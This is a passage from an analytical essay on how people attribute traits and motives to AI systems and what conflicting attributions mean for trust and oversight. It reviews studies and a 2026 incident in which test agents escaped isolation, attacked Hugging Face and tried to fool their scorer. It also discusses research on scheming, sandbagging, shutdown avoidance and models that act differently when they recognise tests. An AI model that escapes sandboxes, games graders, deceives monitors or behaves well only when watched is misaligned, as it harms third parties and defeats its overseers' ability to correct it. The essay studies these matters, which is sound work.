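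The average participant rated ChatGPT 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Reliance was highest when people rated it high on intelligence and low on experience, so people who see it this way are not put off, at least on a factual quiz.

### Warmth, competence and empathy

To find out which traits cause trust, researchers have to vary them. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, did this by giving written instructions to one of Google's Gemini models. For 58 participants, they set the chatbot's warmth and competence each to a minimal, medium or maximal level, which gave nine combinations. For another 57, they varied cognitive empathy (working out what somebody feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) in the same way. Each participant had two exchanges with each combination, 18 in total, on one topic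 such as biology or relationship advice, and rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two exchanges.

| Trait raised from minimal to maximal | Change in trust | Change in human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +0.60 | +1.31 |
| Competence | +2.31 | No reliable change |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Affective empathy | No reliable change | +0.49 |

Competence raised trust the most, and warmth did the most to make the chatbot seem human. Most of the gain came from moving from minimal to medium levels, so the results are more relevant to avoiding an incompetent or cold chatbot than to perfecting a good one. The study covers more than 2,000 exchanges but only 115 people, whose average age was 21. It measured stated trust and did not test whether anyone acted on the chatbot's answers.

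Suppose the cold, incompetent version scored 3 for trust. The separate effects of warmth and competence in the table would then predict 3.6 for the warm, incompetent version, 5.3 for the cold, competent one, and 5.9 for the warm, competent one. If a mismatch between the two traits were itself off-putting, the two mixed versions would score lower than predicted. Kadambi and colleagues tested for such an interaction and found no sign of one for trust.

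They remark in their discussion that friendliness without competence made the chatbot seem less human, but they found no reliable interaction there either. With only 58 people, they could have missed a modest negative effect. A person can also easily be both warm and incompetent, so the study tested a combination that is unusual or unwelcome rather than contradictory.

### Autonomy, sentience and threat

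*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that varied autonomy and sentience, two traits that stories about AI often combine. Across the experiments, 2,702 people in the United States read about Corion, an invented assistant that does calculations and summarises information. The autonomous Corion could switch itself on, and when a cool breeze came in, it stopped its calculations to read about wind. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze. The first two experiments varied one trait each, and the last two used all four combinations of the traits being present or absent.

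Autonomy increased perceived threat in all three experiments that varied it. Sentience did so only in the second experiment, where readers had to guess how autonomous Corion was. These effects were small. In the first experiment, autonomy raised the threat rating by about half a point out of seven, and in the fourth and largest, it accounted for about 0.3 per cent of the variation. Both traits also made people think that AI systems deserve more moral consideration, with sentience having a somewhat larger effect.

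Pauketat and colleagues did not measure trust, and perceived threat is a poor substitute for it. They asked participants about harm from robots and AI in general, for instance to future generations. Someone can fear such harm and still accept Corion's arithmetic. They can also think both that Corion deserves respect and that machines like it are dangerous.

People who read that Corion was sentient also rated it as more autonomous, even when the text described it as unable to act independently, so a sentient assistant with no autonomy goes against what people expect. In the second experiment, sentience raised support for banning advanced AI. In the third, which named the traits as "autonomy" and "sentience", it lowered support. One explanation Pauketat and colleagues offer is that the labels separated two ideas that people usually hold together. When they removed the labels for the fourth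 experiment, the effect disappeared. But they had also suggested that news about ChatGPT could account for the change, and they never compared labelled and unlabelled versions within a single experiment. For threat, neither the third nor the fourth experiment found an interaction between the traits, although a clash with expectations might have unsettled people.

### Humanlike wording

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people trust products more when they are described in human terms, as they should if attributing a mind to a system always increased trust. The study used 954 participants and eight pairs of invented products. In each pair, one product had a humanlike description, with words such as "know" or "decide", and the other had a plain one. The researchers chose at random which product got which description. Participants then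 answered one or both of two questions: which product they would trust more for their own use, and which would give its users better output.

For their own use, people chose the product with the humanlike description in 2,544 of 4,985 cases, or 51 per cent. The result for output was also 51 per cent. With this many choices, a large overall effect of wording would have shown up.

Opposing effects may cancel out in a null average result. People preferred the humanlike wording for both personal assistants, but for the two legal tools, they preferred one in humanlike language and the other in plain language. Some of these differences could be chance, since the researchers made many comparisons and few differences held up in both studies. A humanlike verb in a product description is also a weak stimulus. Inie and colleagues did not ask whether participants saw more of a mind in the products described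 that way, so the wording may have failed to change trust because it failed to change attributions. Several participants wrote that they distrusted both products and had picked the one that would do less damage.

Stronger cues have affected trust. In research that Colombatto and colleagues review, people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice, although these had nothing to do with how well it drove. People were also slower to lose trust in a humanlike agent after seeing it make mistakes. The second finding matters more for calibration, because a user who discounts errors will keep relying on a system after evidence shows that they shouldn't. But Colombatto and colleagues also cite an experiment in which human likeness affected people's stated trust more than their behaviour, which followed the accuracy of the advice more closely. As with the effect of telling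 people that a chatbot has caring motives, a change in ratings need not change decisions.

### From one answer to the next task

Nobody can test a system on everything, so people judge how it will do on one task from how it did on another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 such judgements. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how it had answered another and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and moral reasoning. The main survey covered only language models, so the comparison with human agents mentioned earlier relies on He and colleagues' summary of this work.

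For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their expectations. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict when they would. It predicted a revision in 46 per cent of cases after a wrong answer, but in only 32 per cent after a right one. The difficulty of the questions also mattered. In one example, a right answer to an easy question about colours would hardly affect people's expectations for a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer would lower them. Most people would judge a pupil the same way, because a pupil who can't mix colours is unlikely to manage chemistry.

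Language models have often broken this pattern. Llama 2, a model from 2023, correctly said that Hume based morality on sympathy, but failed to say which of two acts was clearly wrong: stabbing a man in the heart or taking away a son's games for skipping school. It also tracked the positions in a football team as the players swapped places, but failed an almost identical question. In each case, seeing the right answer had made people more confident that the model would get the other question right.

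Vafa and colleagues then asked how costly such misjudgements would be. Suppose a right answer gains a user 1 and a wrong one costs her α. If she thinks the model will be right with probability b, she should use it only when b is greater than α(1 − b), which means:

b > α / (1 + α)

The threshold is 50 per cent if a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, and 99 per cent if one mistake cancels out 99 right answers. Of the eight models, GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best at the 50 per cent threshold, scoring 0.57 out of 1, but came last at 99 per cent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people can place false confidence in capable models where mistakes are serious. However, the scores at 99 per cent ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the expectations came from the small model's predictions about people, not from users deciding what to delegate. The eight models are also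 several generations old. Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, and people may have learned to expect different ones.

One reason people generalise in this way is that they judge language models by what humans find difficult, a habit that Dreyfuss and Raux found in work summarised by He and colleagues. A user who sees a system solve a hard problem may then trust it with an easy one that it gets wrong, and if she sees the same system fail at an easy problem, she may stop giving it hard ones that it could have solved. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also reports that people expect an AI system's abilities to rise and fall together, and continue to expect this after seeing evidence to the contrary.

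This expectation may produce much of the conflict between "brilliant" and "stupid". A user who thinks of competence as one quantity takes a success as evidence that it is high and a failure as evidence that it is low, so she ends up with two opposite judgements about the same thing. She would avoid this conflict if she judged each task separately. Still, her habit of treating competence as one quantity is understandable. Freire and colleagues point out that Descartes took the ability to respond sensibly in endlessly varied situations as the only reliable outward sign of reason. Fluent talk and general understanding usually come together in people, but language models have weakened that link.

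More recent work suggests that experience with current systems has not removed the problem. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compares easy and difficult versions of the same tasks, such as naming one other word for "enjoy" or naming five, and reports that people overestimate how much AI helps with the simple ones. This mistake concerns time and effort, while those Vafa and colleagues studied concern correctness, but in both cases people misjudge which tasks are worth handing over. Such misjudgments can have serious consequences at work. He and colleagues describe an experiment in which management consultants with access to GPT-4 did worse on a task beyond its abilities. In their own mathematical model, people who project onto a system can likewise delegate to it too early.

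One response is to leave less of the judgement to the user. A system by Noti and Chen, mentioned by He and colleagues, offers advice only when the advice is likely to help, and it led to better decisions than a system without that limit.

### The same average, different mistakes

A user can trust a system too much on one task and too little on another, and a measure of her average trust will show neither mistake. Suppose a system is right 90 per cent of the time on task A and 50 per cent on task B, and each user faces 100 cases of each task. A user who doesn't follow the system works out the answer herself and is right 70 per cent of the time on either task. She can't tell in advance which of the system's answers are wrong.

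| User | A cases followed | B cases followed | Average reliance | Wrong answers accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the tasks the wrong way round | 50 | 90 | 70% | 50 | 68 |
| Swings between trust and distrust | 70 | 70 | 70% | 42 | 60 |
| Relies more where the system is better | 90 | 50 | 70% | 34 | 52 |

The first user accepts the system's answer in 50 A cases, 5 of them wrongly, and in 90 B cases, 45 of them wrongly. The third accepts 9 wrong answers on A and 25 on B. Each user also makes mistakes in the 60 cases she decides herself. All three would look identical in a survey of how often they follow the system, although the first makes 16 more errors than the third. If the third followed the system in every A case and no B cases, she would make fewer errors, 40 in total, with an average reliance of only 50 per cent, so raising her trust would be the wrong aim.

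The second user attributes contradictory traits to the system. On seven days out of ten she thinks it is brilliant and follows it in everything, and on the other three she thinks it is useless and ignores it. Neither the system nor her evidence has changed. She makes 60 errors, 8 more than the third user, because her reliance does not depend on the task. But a perfectly consistent user who followed the system in a random 70 per cent of cases every day would also make 60 errors, and the first user, who may hold one settled opinion of the system, does worse than either.

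In this example, inconsistency itself does no harm. The harm comes from relying on the system when it is unreliable or not relying on it when it is reliable, and people with consistent beliefs can make both mistakes. But the example leaves out some ways in which swinging between trust and distrust could be worse. If a user happens to trust the system more when the stakes are high, her errors will do more harm than their number suggests. A user who keeps changing her mind may also learn more slowly which tasks the system is good at, because she has no stable expectation to compare with the results.

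### Trust and distrust together

A person who says she both trusts and distrusts a system may be describing her attitude accurately. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have too often treated distrust as a lack of trust that better design should fix. They credit Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), who wrote about relations within organisations, with the first clear statement that trust and distrust are not opposites. On that view, distrust is a confident negative expectation about what somebody will do, so a person who has never heard of a system lacks trust in it but doesn't distrust it.

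Paaßen and colleagues describe three positions among researchers. Some treat trust and distrust as two ends of one scale. Others add a neutral zone in the middle, where people are suspicious and look for more information. A third group treats trust and distrust as separate dimensions, so a person can be high on both. Paaßen and colleagues broadly agree with the third group. The choice affects measurement. For example, Colombatto and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust on a single scale from none to a lot, so someone who marked the middle could have been indifferent or could have had strong reasons both to trust and to distrust.

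In one of their examples, a user trusts a system to do what its developers trained it for and distrusts it on anything else. By the test for contradiction, these judgements don't contradict each other because they apply to different conditions. Holding both is also an example of good calibration. The third user in the table has this attitude.

Another example is an insurer that uses a system to predict which customers will fall ill, so that it can charge them more. Independent agencies may have certified the system as accurate, and a customer can believe its predictions. She can still distrust how the insurer uses them, because it profits from high estimates of risk and its interests conflict with hers. No improvement to the system would remove her reason for distrust, so a developer would be wrong to count it as a fault in the product.

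In both examples, trust and distrust can coexist because they are directed at different things. They can also coexist over a single answer if the user checks it before using it. The user with the accounts might let the agent draft every entry because it is usually right, and read each one before filing it because it is sometimes wrong. Her use of the drafts expresses trust and her checking expresses distrust, and neither is a mistake. An experiment that only counts how often people accept advice would record her as relying on the agent completely. To distinguish her from somebody who files the drafts unread, researchers would also have to record how often people check.

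General suspicion is less useful. In research that Paaßen and colleagues review, distrustful people considered more alternatives and did better in unusual situations where routine strategies fail, but they were also more inclined to reject true information. The psychologist Ruth Mayo therefore recommends pausing to ask whether a claim is accurate before believing or rejecting it. She adds that this helps only people who already know something about the subject, and those are often not the people who turn to a chatbot.

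Some philosophers reserve "trust" for relationships in which one party can betray the other, and think that people can only rely on a machine, as they rely on a car. If they are right, a user who feels betrayed by her agent has misunderstood what it is, in addition to any mistake about how often it is correct. Paaßen and colleagues leave open whether people can trust a machine in this sense. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiment of their own showing that people who trust and distrust a system at the same time make better decisions.

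### Whether the contradiction itself does harm

None of these studies isolates the effect of attributing contradictory traits to a system. Colombatto and colleagues measured several attributions in each person, but the ones they compared can all be true of one system. Kadambi and colleagues and Pauketat and colleagues deliberately combined traits, and their tests for interactions provide the closest evidence. They found no extra loss of trust from a mismatch between warmth and competence and no extra threat from an unusual mixture of autonomy and sentience, but none of these traits excludes another. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the invented system Theta gave contradictory answers, but people who noticed this could still hold a consistent view of Theta as unreliable.

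A fair test would have to separate the effect of contradiction from the effects of negative information and uncertainty, which usually accompany it. A user who hears that an agent both admits its mistakes and hides them has heard something bad about it, and she also doesn't know what it will do next. Either could lower her trust on its own. Researchers could give four groups different descriptions of the same agent, then have every group work with it on one task it does well and one it does badly.

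| Group | What participants read about the agent |
|---|---|
| Consistent | It admits its mistakes when asked |
| Conditional | It admits mistakes in accounts but hides them in travel bookings |
| Uncertain | Testers don't know whether it admits its mistakes |
| Contradictory | It admits its mistakes when asked, and it hides them when asked |

The key comparison is between the last two groups, because neither has a usable prediction but only one has received incompatible claims. If that group followed the agent less often than the other, the contradiction would have affected reliance. If its reliance also matched the agent's performance on the two tasks less closely, the contradiction would have harmed calibration. If the two groups behaved alike, the harm would come from lacking a prediction, and an honest statement of uncertainty would be no better for users than contradictory claims.

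The researchers would also need to ask participants afterwards how they had interpreted the description. People are good at reconciling opposite traits, and some in the contradictory group would probably invent a rule that does this, for example that the agent admits small mistakes and hides large ones. They would then have a consistent theory of the agent, and might check only the large sums.

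## What conflicting attributions do to oversight

Oversight is the work people do to check, correct and limit what an AI system does. A user can often keep working without deciding why her agent did something odd, but someone who has to prevent it from happening again usually needs to decide, because the right correction depends on the cause.

### How a motive points to a remedy

Suppose the user's accounts don't balance, and her agent invents a small payment to make them balance. She could read this as an error, eagerness to pass a test, or hostility.

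| Reading | Remedy that fits | What could happen if the reading is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Error: the agent misread an invoice | Clearer invoices and instructions | An agent that knew the rule breaks it again |
| Eagerness to pass: balanced accounts count as success | Credit for reporting a gap it can't explain | A hostile agent reports small gaps and hides large ones |
| Hostility: the agent is covering up a theft | Cut off its access and distrust its explanations | The next agent does the same, because success still means balanced accounts |

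Some remedies work whatever the motive. If the agent can't add a payment without her approval, she has a chance to catch the invented one in all three cases. But she still needs some idea of the motive to guess where the problem will turn up next. An agent that misreads one supplier's invoices will go wrong with that supplier, while one that is eager to pass will go wrong whenever the accounts don't balance.

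AI safety researchers often separate capability failures, in which a system can't do its task, from alignment failures, in which it does the task in a way that conflicts with what people expected. The Indian Express' *Did OpenAI's AI agents go 'rogue'?* (2026) uses this distinction to explain a security breach that July. The distinction separates a misread invoice from eagerness and hostility, but it doesn't separate those two from each other, and most of the argument about the breach was over them.

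### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model of its own could exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards so that the test would show the models' full abilities. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

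The first press reports described the agents' characters very differently. Cameron (2026) wrote in Scientific American, in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, that the agent "ran amok". On the same day, the magazine published *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), which questioned such language. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed for the article, said that the agent had done what it was asked to do, and had cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted "rogue" as a word for behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not as a claim about malicious goals.

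These disagreements are between people, so nobody has contradicted themselves. Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) combines both ideas, describing an agent that "went rogue" and broke in "to satisfy its testing goal". The two phrases are compatible in Hobbhahn's sense of "rogue", but a reader who takes the word to mean rebellion would look for a different remedy from one who notices the testing goal.

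Another expert, the security researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer, described a more specific motive in The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), comparing the agent to a student who breaks into the teacher's house to steal the answer key. In the same article, the social scientist Hannes Cools objected to talk of an agent acting on its own because it takes some of the blame off the company. He said that people had decided to switch off the safeguards and that the agent had followed its instructions.

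A month later, investigators who had seen the agents' own records gave a different answer. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that would grade their work, and that stealing answers was a lesser motive.

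OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that nobody could solve in the required way. Within hours the agents found another way to produce the correct answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check their method, so they looked for ways to make an illegitimate answer seem legitimate. They spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' records. When the classifier had to pick one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The answer-key story is therefore more incomplete than false, though METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and notes that the two motives were often hard to tell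 apart.

Error is the least likely of the three readings. METR checked a sample of 10 to 30 records for signs that the agents knew they were doing something unintended, and found that they often wrote that they did. It found none that thought the attack was part of the task. The evidence on hostility is weaker. In the cases METR saw, agents that discussed tampering with their records aimed to fool the scorer, not people, and one agent held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. But the investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

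Some of the reasoning fits none of the three readings. According to the classifier, 21 of the 100 agents were motivated partly by helping other agents, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. A reviewer who could choose only "error", "eagerness" or "hostility" would have missed this motive, although it suggests a separate remedy, limiting contact between agents.

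Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a later Romanian article relaying Fortune's reporting, describes the attack as an attempt to hide earlier cheating. This motive is closer to METR's account than the answer-key motive is, provided that the agents were hiding the cheating from the scorer. The article also reports an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors, who found that an agent that couldn't solve its task got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the behaviour.

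The incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose that a pass is worth 1 point and a fail 0, and that a cheat has a 20 per cent chance of going unnoticed. An honest admission earns 0, while cheating earns 0.2 on average. If being caught cost an extra c points, cheating would earn:

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × c

This is below zero once the penalty c exceeds 0.25, so a modest penalty would make honesty the better choice. At a 50 per cent chance of going unnoticed, the penalty would have to exceed 1 point. The calculation assumes that the agents were responding to the grade, as one would expect if earlier training had rewarded passing similar tests. A grade penalty would be a poor remedy for an agent that wanted to do damage and didn't care about its grade.

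In its technical report, OpenAI calls the agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. It discusses them under "reward hacking", which means earning a reward by a route the developers didn't want. Its plan includes changes to training to address reward hacking, but also allows for other explanations. Tighter network security limits agents whatever their motives, and monitoring their reasoning can help to tell one motive from another.

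Focusing on the agents' motives can also draw attention away from people. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, weeks before the breach, OpenAI missed several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. Staff may have taken those signs for harmless errors, which would be a mistake about the agents' motives. Or nobody may have looked at them, and better theories of what agents want would not fix that.

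The incident also shows why a reviewer has to say whether a trait belongs to a single agent or to the model it runs on. About 1,200 agents were in contact with one another, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, an online copy of the METR report, asked for that agent's name so that people could honour virtuous agents. But about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the same research model, so the one that refused was probably a copy of the model behind most of the attackers. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active as the attack got under way soon joined it. Anyone deciding what to do with the model needs to know how often its copies refuse, not just that one did.

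### The dispute over scheming research

Some researchers think present evidence doesn't justify describing these systems in terms of motives. They mainly criticize research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", her trainers thought she had invented a phrase. Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that trainers had been prompting the signs without noticing, and that Nim might simply have been signing until food arrived.

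Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar weaknesses in studies of scheming. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a test that keeps out bots. People who retell it usually leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers had told the model to give wrong answers, so the result may only show that it follows instructions. In another study, a model blackmailed a fictional employee, but the researchers had written the scenario so that the model had no other way to reach its goal.

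A frightening story can also make an ordinary result look sinister. Researchers have told models to solve a series of problems, then to shut down partway through, and reported that the models sometimes avoided the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model told to recommend one dessert and told that another is better might waver in the same way without alarming anyone.

They don't claim that scheming is impossible, and they accept some of the evidence. One study reported that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its games against a strong chess program, and they think the charge of cheating is warranted there. But they object that the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, when these may have been bad moves.

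*On the Psychology of a Large Language Model* makes a stronger claim, using projection in the psychoanalytic sense. It argues that researchers who study "deceptive" and "scheming" AI are projecting onto an opaque machine the part of themselves that they disown, which the psychiatrist Carl Jung called the Shadow. On this view, the real danger is that a text generator with no reason of its own gets connected to tools and to people who trust it. The experiments on defensive projection in the first section give the claim some plausibility, but their participants were judging other people. Supporting it for AI would require evidence that researchers who disown a trait see more of it in a model than other researchers who read the same records. Such evidence would explain why those researchers attributed the trait to the model, but it wouldn't show that they were wrong.

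The reply to both criticisms is that describing a system in terms of goals is justified when the description predicts behaviour. Marks and colleagues make the best case for this reply, though they were not answering Summerfield and colleagues. They think it risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, the character the network produces. Their persona selection model yields predictions that a list of past outputs would not. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model on text stating that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. The model had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so, but it answered in German when told to be Pangolin.

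Both sides describe language models as role-players. Summerfield and colleagues compare them to an actor who plays a gangster, and say that what the gangster does on stage doesn't predict what the actor will do elsewhere. Marks and colleagues think that a trait the Assistant acquires in training does carry over to new situations, as when a model trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people. So the two sides disagree largely about how far behaviour in one setting predicts behaviour in another, which experiments can settle.

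Some evidence from 2026 favours carry-over. According to Financiarul, Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for taking shortcuts on tasks with known loopholes, and the model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations. In one exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers. The Hugging Face incident is a partial answer to the criticism that such scenarios are contrived, because nobody had written a story in which the agents were supposed to attack a real company. The goal of getting past the scorer also explains why agents that already had the answers kept going, which the goal of getting answers does not.

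But METR had no control group, and much of its evidence about motives is what the agents wrote while reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues note that researchers dispute how well such text reflects what produces the answer. In one study, models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. So the critics are still right to demand comparisons, even though the incident makes it hard to dismiss goal-based descriptions as projection.

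### Testing for a hidden motive

We could compare the agents' behaviour before and after changing the test. The table shows what we should expect in a case like the Hugging Face incident, assuming the agents can't tell why the test changed.

| Change to the test | If it was error | If it was eagerness to pass | If it was hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the limits more clearly | Fewer break-ins | Little change | Little change |
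| Set only tasks that agents can solve | Little change | Fewer break-ins | Little change |
| Give credit for reporting an impossible task | Little change | Fewer break-ins | Little change |
| Add a chance to do damage that earns no credit | Taken only by accident | Rarely taken | Often taken |

METR reports that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. We would expect this from eagerness, as described in the second row, but nobody assigned the tasks to test that prediction.

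A suspicion that the system behaves well only because people are watching is harder to test. In the earlier example of a kind agent that might be a schemer, kindness was no evidence either way, because a perfect imitator would be just as kind. The same holds for obedience: if an obedient system and a deceptive one both comply with the rules 95 per cent of the time when watched, a reviewer can't tell which one she has by watching it comply.

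She can learn something if the rates differ when the system believes nobody is watching. Suppose that an obedient system still complies 95 per cent of the time and a deceptive one only 40 per cent, and that she starts with odds of 9 to 1 that hers is obedient. After one compliant act in such a test, the odds become:

9 × (0.95 / 0.40) = 21.4, or about 21 to 1

Her probability that the system is obedient has risen from 90 to about 96 per cent. She would learn more from a violation. The odds of obedience would fall to 9 × (0.05 / 0.60) = 0.75, or 3 to 4, so she would then think the system slightly more likely to be deceptive than obedient.

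The test fails if the system recognises it, because a deceptive system would then behave as it does when watched. If it recognises the test some of the time, the evidence is weaker:

| Chance that a deceptive system recognises the test | Its compliance rate in the test | Odds of obedience after one compliant act |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 21 to 1 |
| 50% | 67.5% | 13 to 1 |
| 90% | 89.5% | 9.6 to 1 |
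| 100% | 95% | 9 to 1 |

Repeating a test that the system always recognises doesn't help, since a thousand compliant acts would still leave the odds at 9 to 1. This is a concern because models can tell records of tests from records of ordinary conversations at better than chance, although Summerfield and colleagues object that sorting other conversations isn't the same as knowing that you are being tested. Marks and colleagues describe more direct evidence from a model that researchers trained on documents stating that it adds certain labels to its code only during evaluations. The model added the labels when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

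Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, discusses the extreme case, in which a model with bad goals might do nothing wrong for months because it has decided that it can't risk getting caught. Good behaviour in use would then not be enough to show that the model was safe. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for its earlier models, because it would expect less capable schemers to fail visibly first. It also cites limited research into the models' internal workings. Such research is valuable here because it doesn't depend on whether the model thinks it is being watched.

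A test also has to be safe if the suspicion turns out to be right, which can conflict with making it realistic. The user who suspects that her agent will be kind only until it has access to her bank account shouldn't test this with her savings. She could give it a dummy account, as long as the dummy is convincing and nothing in it leads to the real one. OpenAI's test environment was also supposed to be isolated, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that might otherwise have stopped the agents.

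### The best-aligned model and the greatest risk

Reviewers sometimes face two official statements that sound contradictory. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes two such statements from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released, by a significant margin, on nearly everything it could measure. It also said the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

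Both can be true, because the first statement is about propensity, the tendency to attempt something, and the second is about risk, which also depends on what happens next. In its risk update, Anthropic says that a model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and the attempt succeeds. Mythos Preview was much more capable than earlier models, including at getting round restrictions, and people used it with less supervision. A simple example with invented numbers shows the effect:

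| Model | Failures | Harm per failure | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Newer | 1 in 5,000 | 100 | 0.02 |

The newer model fails a fifth as often, but each failure does ten times as much harm, so the risk per task doubles. Risk can also change while the model's character stays the same. If better monitoring stopped half of the model's failures before they did any harm, the risk per task would return to 0.01. If people gave it three times as many tasks, the total risk would triple.

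Somebody who thought the two statements contradicted each other might believe only one. If she believed "best aligned", she could relax her checks just as mistakes became more harmful. She could instead believe "greatest risk", conclude that training had made the model's character worse, and undo training that had worked. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for its previous models.

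These are a company's judgements of its own product, and they soon go out of date. Anthropic later judged that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in tests of its behaviour and about as well as Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. Anthropic also reported finding errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It did not think these errors made the model unsafe, but it said the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

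### How to record a disposition

A reviewer can avoid many of these confusions by recording a trait in a form others can check. The record needs to state what has the trait, under what conditions it appears, how often it is predicted to appear, and what result would count against the attribution.

The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* uses "recklessness" for cases in which the model seems to ignore obvious or stated safety limits, and explains that the word generally implies nothing about the model's internal reasoning. In one case, a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to end a single evaluation, and it ended all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. The table records this case and the user's remark about her agent, with invented rates.

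| Entry | "It's trying to please me" | "It's reckless" |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer | The persona, under its usual instructions | The network, under several sets of instructions |
| Conditions | The user submits a bad filing system and asks for an opinion | Somebody asks it to stop one job on a shared server and warns it about the others |
| Predicted rate | Praise in 8 of 10 new conversations | Other people's jobs stopped in 3 of 10 attempts |
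| Result that would count against it | Praise in 4 or fewer of 10 | No such case in 10 attempts |

For the last entry, ten attempts without a single case of recklessness would be good evidence that the true rate is below 30 per cent, since a 30 per cent rate would produce that result only 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8 per cent of the time. If the agent praised bad filing 80 per cent of the time, the chance of it doing so in four or fewer of ten conversations would be less than 1 per cent. One attempt would settle neither question, since models often answer identical requests differently.

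Rare behaviour takes far more testing to detect. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs once in 1,000 tasks, a reviewer needs about 3,000 attempts. If the failure occurs once in 5,000 tasks, she needs about 15,000. A model that improves from the first rate to the second therefore becomes safer in one way, but checking it takes about five times as many attempts.

The record doesn't include motive, and it doesn't need to. Two reviewers who disagree about whether an agent is eager or hostile can still agree on how often it broke a rule and under which conditions. If they predict different rates for an untested condition, testing it will show whose prediction is closer. If they predict the same rates under every condition, their disagreement about motive doesn't affect oversight.

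METR has proposed a similar list of questions for investigating incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators should establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. They should also look for the cause in training and ask whether the developer's remedy would address it. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In its own work at OpenAI, it answered the questions about models and conditions but, as agreed beforehand, not those about training or worse behaviour.

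### Whether incoherence harms oversight

The studies and incidents above provide no direct evidence that contradictory attributions make oversight worse. They concern disagreement between people, mistakes about motive, or anthropomorphism in general. To get direct evidence, researchers would have to compare reviewers who hold contradictory views of a system with reviewers who hold consistent ones, and count the problems each group catches.

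Anthropomorphism can mislead people whose job is to hold companies to account. Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, describes how news outlets reported that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had apologised for generating sexualised images of children and was fixing its safeguards. xAI had announced no such thing. A user had asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology", and journalists took the result for an official statement. In another case, publishers suing Google quoted its chatbot Gemini as confirming that a novel was in its training data. On the usual understanding of how such models work, Gemini can't look that up. One of the law firms replied that its case didn't depend on Gemini's answer.

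The journalists in the Grok case consistently treated the chatbot as a spokesman who knew what the company was doing. They were mistaken, though not incoherent, and the mistake would have been just as bad if nobody had ever called Grok a mere tool.

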